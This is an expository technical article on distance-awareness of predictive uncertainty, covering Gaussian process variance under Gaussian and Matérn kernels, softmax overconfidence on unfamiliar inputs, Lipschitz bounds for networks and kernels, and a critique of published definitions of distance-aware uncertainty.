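# Distance-awareness and input sensitivity of predictive uncertainty in neural networks and Gaussian processes

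## Predictive uncertainty, kernels and Gaussian processes

Predictive uncertainty is a model's estimate of how far off its prediction may be. A model that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, usually gives a variance or an interval, while a classifier gives a probability for each class. Because a model learns from a finite set of examples, it will eventually receive an input that resembles none of them. Ideally, its uncertainty would rise with the input's distance from the training data. Researchers call a model with this property distance-aware, and many commonly used models lack it.

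Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, report results for an ordinary neural network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (cats, ships, trucks and so on). The network misclassified 5.79% of new photographs from the same collection, and the probability it gave its chosen class averaged 97.98%. That probability still averaged 87.45% on images of pure random noise and 84.22% on photographs of house numbers, although with ten classes it can be as low as 10%.

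Tang and colleagues report a milder case in the same table. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average top probability of 82.18% on handwritten letters, 58.80% on pictures of clothing and 27.20% on random noise. That ordering looks about right, since letters resemble digits more than noise does. But the photograph classifier had a higher average top probability on noise than on house numbers, and nothing in ordinary training rules this out.

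### Noise and lack of data

A prediction's uncertainty can be aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise, or epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data or a poor choice of model. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with repeated ruler measurements of a table. The readings differ slightly, and the hundredth is as noisy as the first. His example of epistemic uncertainty is a classifier trained on pictures of a hundred dogs and one cat. It fails on many cats, and more pictures of cats would help.

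For a model with adjustable parameters θ, the split has an exact form. Let D be the training data, and suppose that D leaves a whole distribution of values of θ plausible. The law of total variance then gives, for the output y at an input x,

Var(y | x, D) = E_θ( Var(y | x, θ) ) + Var_θ( E(y | x, θ) ).

The term E_θ( Var(y | x, θ) ) is the noise that would remain if someone revealed the right parameters, averaged over the plausible ones. The other term measures how much the plausible parameter values disagree about the prediction, and this disagreement is the epistemic part. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, work the formula out for a linear model with two inputs, y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + noise. If the parameters have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ, the epistemic part is

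s₁²x₁² + s₂²x₂² + 2ρ s₁s₂x₁x₂,

while the aleatoric part is just the noise variance, the same everywhere.

In this example, the epistemic part grows with the input's distance from the origin, and tripling x₁ and x₂ multiplies it by nine. At the origin it is zero even if no training input lies nearby, because every line in this family passes through the same point there. Uncertainty that varies with the input, even uncertainty that grows without limit, therefore need not follow the distance to the data.

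Epistemic uncertainty should depend on distance from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro expects it to be close to zero inside the training set and higher outside it. Noise may also vary between regions (a laser scanner measures distant objects less precisely than near ones), but there is no general reason for it to increase where training examples are missing. A region full of noisy training examples can therefore have a larger total variance than a region with little noise and no examples. Nemani and colleagues point out that you cannot tell from the total alone whether collecting more data would help, and that it may be impossible to separate the two sources cleanly when they interact.

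### Gaussian processes

The Gaussian process is the standard model in which one can write down the epistemic part of predictive uncertainty exactly. It treats the unknown function as random, and the function's values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function m(x), often zero, gives the expected value at x, and a kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. Together they determine the prior, which is the distribution over functions before any data are observed.

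The kernel carries nearly all the assumptions. With r for the distance between two inputs, the Gaussian kernel is

k = exp(−r²/(2l²)).

The number l is the lengthscale. It sets over what distance the values of the function stay correlated: at r = l the correlation under this kernel is 0.61, at r = 3l about 0.01. Other names for the same kernel are RBF and squared exponential. The main alternative is the Matérn family,

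k = (2^(1−ν)/Γ(ν)) · (√(2ν) r/l)^ν · K_ν(√(2ν) r/l),

where Γ is the gamma function and K_ν a modified Bessel function. The formula looks forbidding, but the common members are simple. For ν = 1/2 it reduces to exp(−r/l), and for ν = 3/2 to (1 + √3 r/l) exp(−√3 r/l).

The parameter ν controls the smoothness of the kernel and therefore of the random functions. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, draw samples to show this effect. With ν = 1/2, the functions are continuous but jagged, with no derivative. With ν = 3/2, they can be differentiated once, and with the Gaussian kernel, they can be differentiated any number of times. The Matérn kernel becomes the Gaussian kernel as ν goes to infinity.

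Now suppose that someone observes outputs y₁, …, yₙ at inputs x₁, …, xₙ, each with independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Write C for the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, c(x) for the column of kernel values between x and each of them, y for the column of outputs and m for the column of prior means at the training inputs. Conditioning the prior on the data gives another Gaussian process, the posterior, with

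mean: μ(x) = m(x) + c(x)ᵀ (C + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m),

variance: V(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (C + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x).

The posterior variance V(x) is the prior variance k(x, x) minus a term that reflects how much information the data provide about the function at x. This term is never negative, so data cannot increase the variance. V(x) measures epistemic uncertainty about the function itself. The variance of a new noisy measurement is V(x) + σ².

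Once the kernel and the noise level are fixed, the variance V(x) depends only on where the training inputs lie, and the outputs y affect only the mean. Two experiments that measured at the same fifty inputs therefore get identical error bars, even if one found a gentle slope and the other wild swings. This is convenient for studying distance, but it is also a weakness, because surprising outputs do not widen the error bars. In practice the outputs do affect the variance indirectly, because users commonly choose the lengthscale l and the other kernel parameters by maximising the likelihood of the observed data. Wild swings tend to shorten l, which raises the variance between and beyond the training inputs.

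### A single training point

With one noise-free observation the formulas shrink to a line. The matrix C is the number 1, and c(x) is the number exp(−d²/(2l²)), where d is the distance from x to the training point. The kernel value enters twice, which removes the 2 from the exponent:

V = 1 − exp(−d²/l²).

The variance is zero at the training point, 0.22 at a distance of half a lengthscale, 0.63 at one lengthscale and 0.98 at two, relative to a prior variance of 1. The same calculation gives 1 − k² for the Matérn kernels. The table compares the results.

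| Distance from the training point | Gaussian kernel | Matérn, ν = 3/2 | Matérn, ν = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 l | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 1 l | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 2 l | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 l | 0.9999 | 0.9988 | 0.9975 |
| 30 l | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

The kernels differ considerably close to the data. At a distance d of one tenth of the lengthscale l, the variance is 0.01 with the Gaussian kernel and 0.18 with the roughest Matérn kernel, because for small d it grows approximately as d²/l² with the Gaussian kernel and as 2d/l with the Matérn kernel. The Gaussian kernel gives the smaller variance because it assumes a very smooth function, which cannot change much over a short distance.

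Far from the data, all the columns approach the prior variance. The variance keeps rising with distance, but for the Gaussian kernel it differs by only about one part in ten thousand between three lengthscales and thirty. A little past six lengthscales, double-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. Such a model can distinguish inputs near the data from those far away, but it cannot rank two inputs that are both far away.

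Whether this ceiling is a defect depends on the use. Once the training data carry no information about the function at x, moving x further away gives no reason for more uncertainty, and the model correctly falls back on its prior. But the ceiling equals the prior variance, which the modeller chooses. If the true function takes values far outside the range that is plausible under the prior, the error bars will be too narrow, however far x is from the data.

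Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, measure the return to the prior with a knowledge score, the share of the prior variance that the data have removed. For a Gaussian process, the score lies between 0 and 1. In the one-point example with the Gaussian kernel, it equals exp(−d²/l²), which gives 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02 at the first three distances in the table. The researchers also fitted a Gaussian process to the average electricity use of 370 Portuguese households and used it to forecast beyond the training data. The score fell as the forecast moved away from the last observation, and after many days the predictive variance was too large for the forecast to be useful.

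With a single training point, the posterior variance generally increases with distance from that point under every kernel in the table. With many points, however, the Gaussian kernel can give a variance close to zero at inputs far from all of them.

### Neural classifiers

A neural classifier arrives at its probabilities by another route. Most of the network forms a feature map φ, which turns an input x, say an image, into a vector of D numbers. The output layer multiplies this vector by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, which yields one score per class, z = Wφ(x) + b. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

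p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C)),

where C now stands for the number of classes. Only differences between scores matter. If one of ten scores exceeds the other nine by 5, its class receives a probability of 94%, whatever the scores themselves are. The usual measure of confidence is the largest of the p_j.

The probabilities sum to one over the classes in the training data, so none is left for any other class. *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* describes a medical classifier with three classes that would still choose one of them if given a picture of contact dermatitis or deep vein thrombosis, neither of which is among the three. A nearly even split of the probabilities could serve as a warning, but the softmax formula does not contain the training inputs, so it does not ensure such a split when x is far from them. The training data shaped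 φ, W and b, but after training the network's confidence depends on x only through φ(x). The Gaussian process variance, by contrast, depends on how x compares with every training input, through c(x).

That computation also discards most of what φ(x) contains. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, apply the chain rule to the largest probability and find that its gradient in feature space is a single direction at any given input. For ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 768 features, this leaves 767 directions perpendicular to the gradient in which a small step does not change the confidence to first order. Some of those steps may lead away from everything in the training set. The result is local because the gradient's direction differs between inputs, so it does not prove that confidence stays high over long distances. It does show how an unusual input could change a classifier's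 feature vector without changing its confidence.

### Calibration and detection

Two measures of uncertainty quality recur throughout the literature. To compute the expected calibration error, one groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's mean confidence and its accuracy, weighting each gap by group size. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen input from the distribution that produced the training data. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

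Neither calibration error nor AUROC involves distance. Researchers usually compute calibration error on test data that resemble the training data, and a low error there may not hold on other data. Valdenegro-Toro repeated a 2019 experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, who corrupted test images with increasing severity, and the calibration error of the methods he compared grew with the corruption. AUROC does involve unfamiliar inputs, but it averages over them. In another of his experiments, a network trained on handwritten digits received pictures of clothing. Its uncertainty separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, but some clothing pictures got uncertainty as low as that of clearly written digits.

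We therefore need to ask separately how much a model's outputs change when its input changes, and whether its uncertainty grows as the input moves away from the training data. A classifier that assigned 98% probability to the same class for every image would be completely insensitive to its input, and its uncertainty would never grow.

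## What differentiability does and does not say about sensitivity to inputs

Smoothness alone does not guarantee that a model's output changes gradually. Mathematicians grade smoothness by counting derivatives. A function is in the class C^k if it has k derivatives and the k-th is continuous, and in C^∞ if it has derivatives of every order. Analytic functions meet the stricter condition that, near every point, the function equals its Taylor series about that point. The function that equals exp(−1/x) for positive x and 0 everywhere else is in C^∞ but is not analytic. All its derivatives at zero are 0, so its Taylor series there is 0, but the function is positive immediately to the right of zero.

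None of these classes limits how far the output moves when the input moves. For that one needs a Lipschitz bound. A function f is Lipschitz if some number K satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest K that works.

### Smooth functions can be very sensitive

The function sin(1000x) is analytic, but it rises from −1 to 1 within a distance of 0.0032, and its Lipschitz constant is 1000. The function |x| has no derivative at zero, yet its Lipschitz constant is only 1. The function x² is analytic but has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line, because |x² − y²| = |x + y| · |x − y| and |x + y| can be arbitrarily large. On the interval from −5 to 5, its Lipschitz constant is 10. A constant function is also analytic, and its Lipschitz constant is 0 because its output does not depend on its input.

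No smoothness class limits how sensitive a function can be to its input, because rescaling a function can make it nearly flat or extremely steep without taking it out of the class. If f is in C^k, then so is a·f(bx) for any numbers a and b, and its Lipschitz constant is |ab| times that of f. The same is true of C^∞ and of analytic functions.

A function's sensitivity to its inputs depends on the size of its derivative. By Rademacher's theorem, a function with Lipschitz constant K has a derivative almost everywhere, and the derivative's norm is at most K. Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) use this theorem to connect differentiability and Lipschitz continuity in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*. Conversely, a function whose derivative exists everywhere and never exceeds K in norm is Lipschitz with a constant of at most K.

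Activation functions in neural networks provide similar examples. ReLU, defined as max(0, x), has a corner at zero and a Lipschitz constant of 1. GELU is a smoothed alternative with derivatives of every order, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) gives its Lipschitz constant as about 1.13. Replacing ReLU with GELU therefore slightly raises the limit on sensitivity.

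Self-attention, the operation by which transformers weigh the parts of a text or image against one another, behaves more like x². It has derivatives of every order because it consists of products, exponentials and divisions by positive numbers, but it has no global Lipschitz constant because its sensitivity can grow with the size of the inputs. The constant is finite for inputs within a ball of radius R, and one of the bounds Luo lists grows roughly as R² when R is large.

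Training can greatly change a network's sensitivity to its inputs without changing its smoothness class. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a ReLU network with 256 hidden units on MNIST1D, a small classification task. The largest norm of the network's derivative at any training input grew by a factor of 63 between initialisation and the end of training, but the network was still a piecewise linear function with corners.

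### Local and global properties

Rosca and colleagues argue that differentiability is not a very useful constraint on a model, partly because it is so local. A derivative at x describes the function in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of x. The existence of derivatives everywhere does not limit how much f(x) and f(x′) can differ when x and x′ are 3 apart, while a Lipschitz constant K limits the difference to 3K. Analyticity is less local, since an analytic function's values on any interval determine it everywhere, which matters for the variance under very smooth kernels. But analyticity does not limit how fast the function changes, as sin(1000x) illustrates.

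Their other objection is that differentiability does not let a modeller choose the distance. Whether a function on ordinary d-dimensional space is differentiable does not depend on the norm, but its Lipschitz constant does. For example, suppose f is the sum of the 150,528 numbers that make up a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 if the distance between two images is the total absolute change over all the numbers, about 388 if it is the Euclidean distance, and 150,528 if it is the largest change in any single number. A modeller who cares about particular kinds of change can therefore express this in a Lipschitz bound by choosing a suitable distance.

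Rosca and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of a global constraint: it restricts the model even in regions that contain no data, and natural images occupy only a tiny fraction of the space of possible images. In one of their illustrations, a small network's accuracy fell severely when they held its Lipschitz constant to 1 with spectral normalization, which limits each layer separately. A network with a gradient penalty did much better. The penalty is a term added to the training loss, proportional to the average of (‖∇f(x)‖² − K²)² over a chosen region, typically around the training data.

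The gradient penalty looks like the better choice for accuracy on familiar inputs. It is less reassuring for uncertainty, because a penalty applied near the data does not constrain the slope far away, where out-of-distribution inputs may lie.

### How Lipschitz constants multiply through layers

A network applies one layer after another. If g has Lipschitz constant K_g and f has K_f, then

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ K_f ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ K_f K_g ‖x − x′‖,

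so the constant of the composition is at most the product. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant under Euclidean distance is the largest singular value of W, also called its spectral norm and written ‖W‖ here. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, combine these facts into a bound for a network with L layers whose activation functions have Lipschitz constant at most 1:

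Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

The product of the layers' spectral norms is easy to compute, but it changes exponentially with depth. For fifty layers, the bound is about 10¹⁵ if each layer has spectral norm 2 and about 0.005 if each has spectral norm 0.9.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can also be far higher than the network's true Lipschitz constant. The two are equal only if an input difference can reach each layer in the direction that layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Without an activation function in between, the two layers together return the original input, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product is 100.

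Activation functions add a further gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant. The function |x| is a small ReLU network, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both of its weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the bound is 2, twice the true constant. The excess arises because only one of the two hidden units is active at any nonzero x. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, attribute this kind of looseness to the product bound covering every activation function with Lipschitz constant 1. The bound doesn't use the fact that the slopes of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh lie between 0 and 1. If we replaced ReLU in the example with the absolute value, whose slope is −1 or 1, the network would compute 2|x| and the bound of 2 would be exact.

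Some bounds are tighter than the product but harder to compute. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Their refinement sometimes lowered a simpler upper bound by a factor of 8, but the results remained extremely large for image classifiers such as AlexNet. They left open whether the true constants were also that large. Methods based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, use the restriction on slopes, but they are hard to apply to very large networks. Syed and Hu derive formulas from the same conditions that take less computation because they avoid the optimisation, and these still give tighter bounds than the product.

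The norm of the derivative at any input is a lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant, so Khromov and Singh took the largest norm over the training inputs. In a toy problem with three classes in a two-dimensional square, this lower bound was 136, while the upper bound from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants was 389. They then computed the derivative at a million points spread over the square and found a maximum norm of 144, close to the lower bound. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, which were close to the training points.

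For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the upper and lower bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The space of images is too large to sample densely, so the researchers ran a partial check on a smaller network, ResNet18. They mixed the 1,000 training images with the largest derivatives to make a million new images. The derivative norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence that the product bound is almost uninformative about the network's behaviour around its data. But the mixtures all lie between training images, so the check does not cover inputs far from the data, which are the ones that matter for distance-awareness.

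### Roughness and movement in Gaussian processes

Da Costa, Pförtner and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Path Regularity of Gaussian Processes from the Covariance Kernel*, give the exact relation between the smoothness of a Gaussian process's kernel and that of its random functions. If the kernel k(r) depends only on the distance r between two inputs, its behaviour near r = 0 determines how smooth the functions are. For the functions to have n derivatives, the kernel needs about 2n there. For a Matérn kernel whose parameter ν is not a whole number, the functions have as many continuous derivatives as ν rounded down. They note that all the properties they study are local.

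Neither the lengthscale nor the amplitude affects this count. Changing the lengthscale l stretches the random functions horizontally, and changing the amplitude s, the prior standard deviation of the function at any input, stretches them vertically. Neither adds or removes a derivative, but together they determine how far the function moves. To see this, let the covariance be s²k(r) with k(0) = 1, and let the prior mean be constant. Then

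E( (f(x) − f(x′))² ) = Var f(x) + Var f(x′) − 2 Cov( f(x), f(x′) ) = 2s²(1 − k(r)).

At a distance of r = 0.1, a model with s = 1 and a Gaussian kernel with l = 0.01 has a correlation of exp(−50), which is practically zero. Its mean squared change is therefore 2, as large as for two independent values. At the same distance, a model with s = 1 and a Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 and l = 10 has a correlation of exp(−0.01), or 0.990, and a mean squared change of 0.02. The function with the Gaussian kernel typically changes ten times as much as the one with the Matérn kernel, even though it has derivatives of every order and the Matérn function has none.

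The order reverses at very short distances. The table gives the root-mean-square change in the function.

| Distance r | Gaussian kernel, l = 0.01 | Matérn, ν = 1/2, l = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.00045 |
| 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

For small r, the typical change is about r/l under the Gaussian kernel and √(2r/l) under the Matérn kernel. Dividing by r gives the average slope, which as r shrinks stays at about 1/l, here 100, under the Gaussian kernel but grows without limit under the Matérn kernel. Functions drawn from the Matérn process are therefore not Lipschitz, even though they change so little over any noticeable distance. Da Costa and colleagues show that these functions satisfy only a weaker condition, in which the change over a short distance r is at most a constant times r^γ, for any γ below 1/2.

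A kernel's smoothness controls how the model behaves as the distance between inputs approaches zero. At the distances that separate actual inputs, the model's behaviour depends on the lengthscale and amplitude, so a smoother kernel makes the model less sensitive only if the lengthscale is also suitable.

### Lipschitz constants of kernels

A kernel also has a Lipschitz constant of its own, through its feature map. This is a function φ that sends each input to a vector, usually with infinitely many components, such that the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) equals k(x, x′). If k(0) = 1, the squared distance between two such vectors is

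‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) = 2(1 − k(r)).

This is the mean squared change from before, with s = 1. For the Gaussian kernel, the inequality 1 − e^(−u) ≤ u, with u = r²/(2l²), gives ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ r²/l². The feature map's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1/l, and it is exactly 1/l because the ratio ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖/r approaches 1/l as r goes to zero. So the feature map of the most common infinitely differentiable kernel can have any positive Lipschitz constant, depending on l.

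The constant also limits how fast functions built from the kernel can change. With a zero prior mean, the posterior mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs. Such sums and their limits form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which every function h has a norm ‖h‖. *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) sets out the classic result that |h(x) − h(x′)| is at most ‖h‖ times the distance between φ(x) and φ(x′). With the Gaussian kernel, h therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖h‖/l.

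Fiedler also warns that a Lipschitz kernel does not by itself produce Lipschitz functions. The Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, exp(−r/l), is an example. As a function of one input, it has Lipschitz constant 1/l, the same as the Gaussian kernel's feature map. But its own feature map sends two inputs a small distance r apart to points about √(2r/l) apart, which exceeds any fixed multiple of r once r is small enough.

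*Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stationary kernel has a Lipschitz feature map exactly when the mean squared frequency under its spectral density is finite. The spectral density is the kernel's Fourier transform and describes how much each frequency contributes to the random functions. When this holds and the kernel depends only on distance, the feature map's Lipschitz constant is √(−k″(0)), the square root of the kernel's curvature at zero.

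For the Gaussian kernel, this formula again gives 1/l. For Matérn kernels it gives √(ν/(ν − 1))/l when ν is greater than 1, and otherwise the constant is infinite. The constant is 1.73/l at ν = 3/2 and 1.29/l at ν = 5/2, so at equal lengthscales the rougher kernel has the larger constant. But doubling the lengthscale of the ν = 3/2 kernel reduces its constant to 0.87/l, which is below the Gaussian kernel's 1/l.

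The same researchers study the kernel of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random first-layer weights. If these weights have standard deviation γ, the feature map has Lipschitz constant γ/√2, while the standard layer-by-layer bound is γ. The exact constant is smaller because, at any input, the inactive units would on average contribute half of the squared change if they were active, as in the |x| network above.

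No one has yet proved that networks with finitely many random units approach these constants as they grow wider. Reverdi and colleagues simulated 3,000 random feature maps at each width for three kernels, with inputs between −1 and 1. For all three kernels, the difference between the finite-width and infinite-width constants shrank towards zero.

### Lipschitz bounds for random functions

Functions drawn from a Gaussian process are generally rougher than those in the kernel's Hilbert space, so the bound through ‖h‖ does not cover them. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) derives a high-probability bound instead. It uses the derivative of the Gaussian process, which is itself a Gaussian process whose kernel is found by differentiating the original kernel. A high-probability bound on the magnitude of this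 derivative over a bounded region is also a Lipschitz constant for the function there.

For the Gaussian kernel with a one-dimensional input, the slope at any single point has standard deviation s/l. On an interval one lengthscale long, their formula gives a Lipschitz constant of about 38 s/l with probability at least 99%. Raising the probability to 99.99% increases the constant only to about 39 s/l, because the constant depends on the logarithm of the failure probability. A slope 38 standard deviations from its mean is extremely unlikely, so the bound is very conservative.

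The theorem requires a bounded region because, on the infinite line, a random function with a Gaussian kernel will exceed any given slope somewhere with probability 1, so it has no Lipschitz constant. The theorem also requires the kernel to have continuous derivatives up to fourth order, which excludes the Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2 and ν = 3/2. With ν = 3/2, the random functions still have a continuous derivative, so each of them is Lipschitz on any closed, bounded interval. Differentiability here ensures that a finite constant exists on a bounded region, but the size of the constant still depends on s and l.

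### What an upper bound permits

A Lipschitz constant sets only an upper limit on sensitivity. If an uncertainty estimate u(x) has Lipschitz constant K and is zero at every training input, then u(x) is at most K times the distance from x to the nearest training input. This bound limits how fast uncertainty can rise away from the data, but it does not guarantee that uncertainty rises at all, which distance-awareness requires. Reducing K only lowers the bound, and at K = 0 the uncertainty is zero everywhere.

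The same problem can arise inside a network. A feature map that keeps the first coordinate of a two-dimensional input and discards the second is analytic and has Lipschitz constant 1, but it sends (0, 0) and (0, 1000) to the same feature value. An output layer that receives only this value must give both inputs the same uncertainty. If all the training data lie close to (0, 0), the model will be as confident at (0, 1000), far from the data, as it is at (0, 0). Only a lower bound on the distance between feature values, relative to the distance between inputs, would rule this out.

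## What it means for uncertainty to track distance

Many papers, such as *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026), describe distance-awareness only informally. An exact definition has to specify how to measure the distance from one input to a set of inputs, and what it means for uncertainty to increase with that distance. Published definitions differ on both points, and which of two inputs is farther from the data can depend on the definition used.

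### Average distance

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, gave a definition that later papers build on. A model is distance-aware if some summary u(x) of its uncertainty, such as the variance or the entropy, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x)),

where v is a monotonic function and d(x) is the average squared distance from x to the inputs in the training domain. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, dropped the square and used the plain average distance. So did Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, when they stated a guarantee for their own classifier.

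A data set with two training inputs, at −5 and 5, shows what these definitions require. The last column of the table gives the variance of a noise-free Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel and l = 1.

| Input x | Average distance | Average squared distance | Nearest-point distance | Gaussian process variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 5 | 41 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 (training point) | 5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
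| 6 | 6 | 61 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 10 | 125 | 5 | 1.00 |

Under the plain average, every input from −5 to 5 is equally far from the data, including the training points. Under the squared average, the midpoint is the closest input, with an average squared distance of 25, compared with 50 at the training points. A model that satisfied the 2020 definition with an increasing v could not be more certain at its training points than in the gap between them.

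The trouble is not peculiar to two points. For Euclidean distance, the average squared distance splits into two parts:

average of ‖x − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − x̄‖² + average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²,

where x̄ is the mean of the training inputs. The second part does not depend on x, so the 2020 definition measures only the distance to the mean of the data. If the data form a ring, the empty centre counts as the closest place. The plain average is less extreme, but it is a convex function of x whenever the distance comes from a norm. At the midpoint of two training points it can never exceed the larger of its values at those two points, so it cannot single out a gap between clusters as far from the data. A distance measured along a curved surface could escape this argument.

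Liu and colleagues named a Gaussian process with the Gaussian kernel as a classic model that satisfies their definition, and the 2022 paper repeats the claim. The table contradicts it for both versions. The average squared distance rises from 25 at the midpoint (x = 0) to 50 at the training point (x = 5) and 125 at x = 10, while the variance falls from 1 to 0 and then returns to 1, so the variance is not a monotonic function of that distance. Under the plain average, the inputs 0 and 5 have the same distance but variances of 1 and 0.

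Ordinary Bayesian linear regression satisfies the version of the definition that uses squared distance. Suppose the model is y = θ₀ + θ₁x + noise, with independent priors of variance 1 on both parameters and noise of variance 1. After observations at −5 and 5, the posterior variance is 1/3 + x²/51, which increases with x² and therefore with the average squared distance. The variance is 0.33 at x = 0, midway between the training points, and rises to 0.82 at the training points. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) treats the growth of a linear model's variance away from the origin as a pathology to be corrected. The definition does not express the intended property, because this model satisfies it and the Gaussian process does not.

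### Distance to the nearest training point

Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman (2025), in *Distance-Aware Error for Spline Networks*, replaced the average with the minimum. Spline networks are neural networks built from piecewise polynomials, and the researchers wanted an error bound u(x) for them that grows away from the data. Their distance is

d(x) = min over training inputs τ of d_u(x, τ) = d_u(x, τ*),

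where τ* is the training input nearest to x (or the nearest of a chosen subset). The uncertainty is distance-aware if it increases monotonically with d(x). When both functions are differentiable, they write the condition as

∇u(x)ᵀ ∇d_u(x, τ*) ≥ 0 for every x.

That is, a small step directly away from the nearest training point must not reduce the uncertainty.

Nobody can check this at every point of a continuous space, so they proposed a sampled version, sampled distance-awareness or SDA. One draws N test points x_t, finds the nearest training point τ* for each, and computes

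SDA = (1/N) · Σ 1[ ∇u(x_t)ᵀ (x_t − τ*) ≥ 0 ],

where 1[·] is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. The vector x_t − τ* is the gradient of half the squared Euclidean distance, and it points the same way as the gradient of the distance itself.

*Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) uses a strict inequality in the definition but keeps "greater than or equal to" in the SDA formula. A model with the same uncertainty everywhere has a zero gradient, so it gets a perfect SDA of 1 even though it fails the strict condition at every point. A Gaussian process also passes the sampled test far from its data, where rounding makes the variance exactly 1 and the uncertainty no longer rises. The researchers present SDA as an empirical comparison between methods, with no guarantee that the definition holds everywhere.

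The gradient condition is also weaker than the definition it is supposed to express. If u is an increasing function of d, any two inputs at the same distance must have the same uncertainty. The gradient condition only restricts how uncertainty changes near each input, so it would still hold if uncertainty rose slowly around one training point and steeply around another.

The definition also leaves the choice of d_u open. Ataei and colleagues allow non-Euclidean distances, and they show that one of their error bounds is distance-aware when d_u is the product of the distances to several nearby training points. This is legitimate if the distance is stated in advance. Otherwise the definition excludes almost nothing, because any uncertainty that is zero at the training points and positive elsewhere is distance-aware if the uncertainty itself is used as the distance. For the SDA score, Ataei and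 colleagues use Euclidean distance, which makes scores comparable, and *Draining Fictitious Knots* (Ataei, Khojasteh and Dhiman, 2026) does the same.

### The Gaussian process under the nearest-point definition

The belief that a Gaussian process with the Gaussian kernel is distance-aware persists. *ContraMap* (2026), a paper on maps for robots, cites as known that the variance of such a process increases with distance from the training data. This claim is closer to true under the nearest-point definition than under the definitions that use averages, but it still holds only loosely.

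Take noise-free observations at 0 and 1 and a lengthscale of 1. The correlation between the two training values is exp(−1/2) = 0.607. At x = 0.5, the kernel value with each training point is exp(−1/8) = 0.882, and the formula for the posterior variance gives

V(0.5) = 1 − 2 · 0.882² / (1 + 0.607) = 0.03.

At x = 1.5, the kernel values are 0.325 and 0.882, and the variance is 0.15. This is five times the variance at the midpoint, although both inputs lie 0.5 from the nearest training point. An input closer to the data can even have a larger variance. At x = 1.25, 0.25 from the nearest training point, the variance is 0.034, slightly more than at the midpoint, which is twice as far away.

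This is because the midpoint has data on both sides. A smooth function that passes through two known values can vary little between them but much more beyond the last observation. Unlike nearest-point distance, which uses only one training point, the Gaussian process uses all of them jointly.

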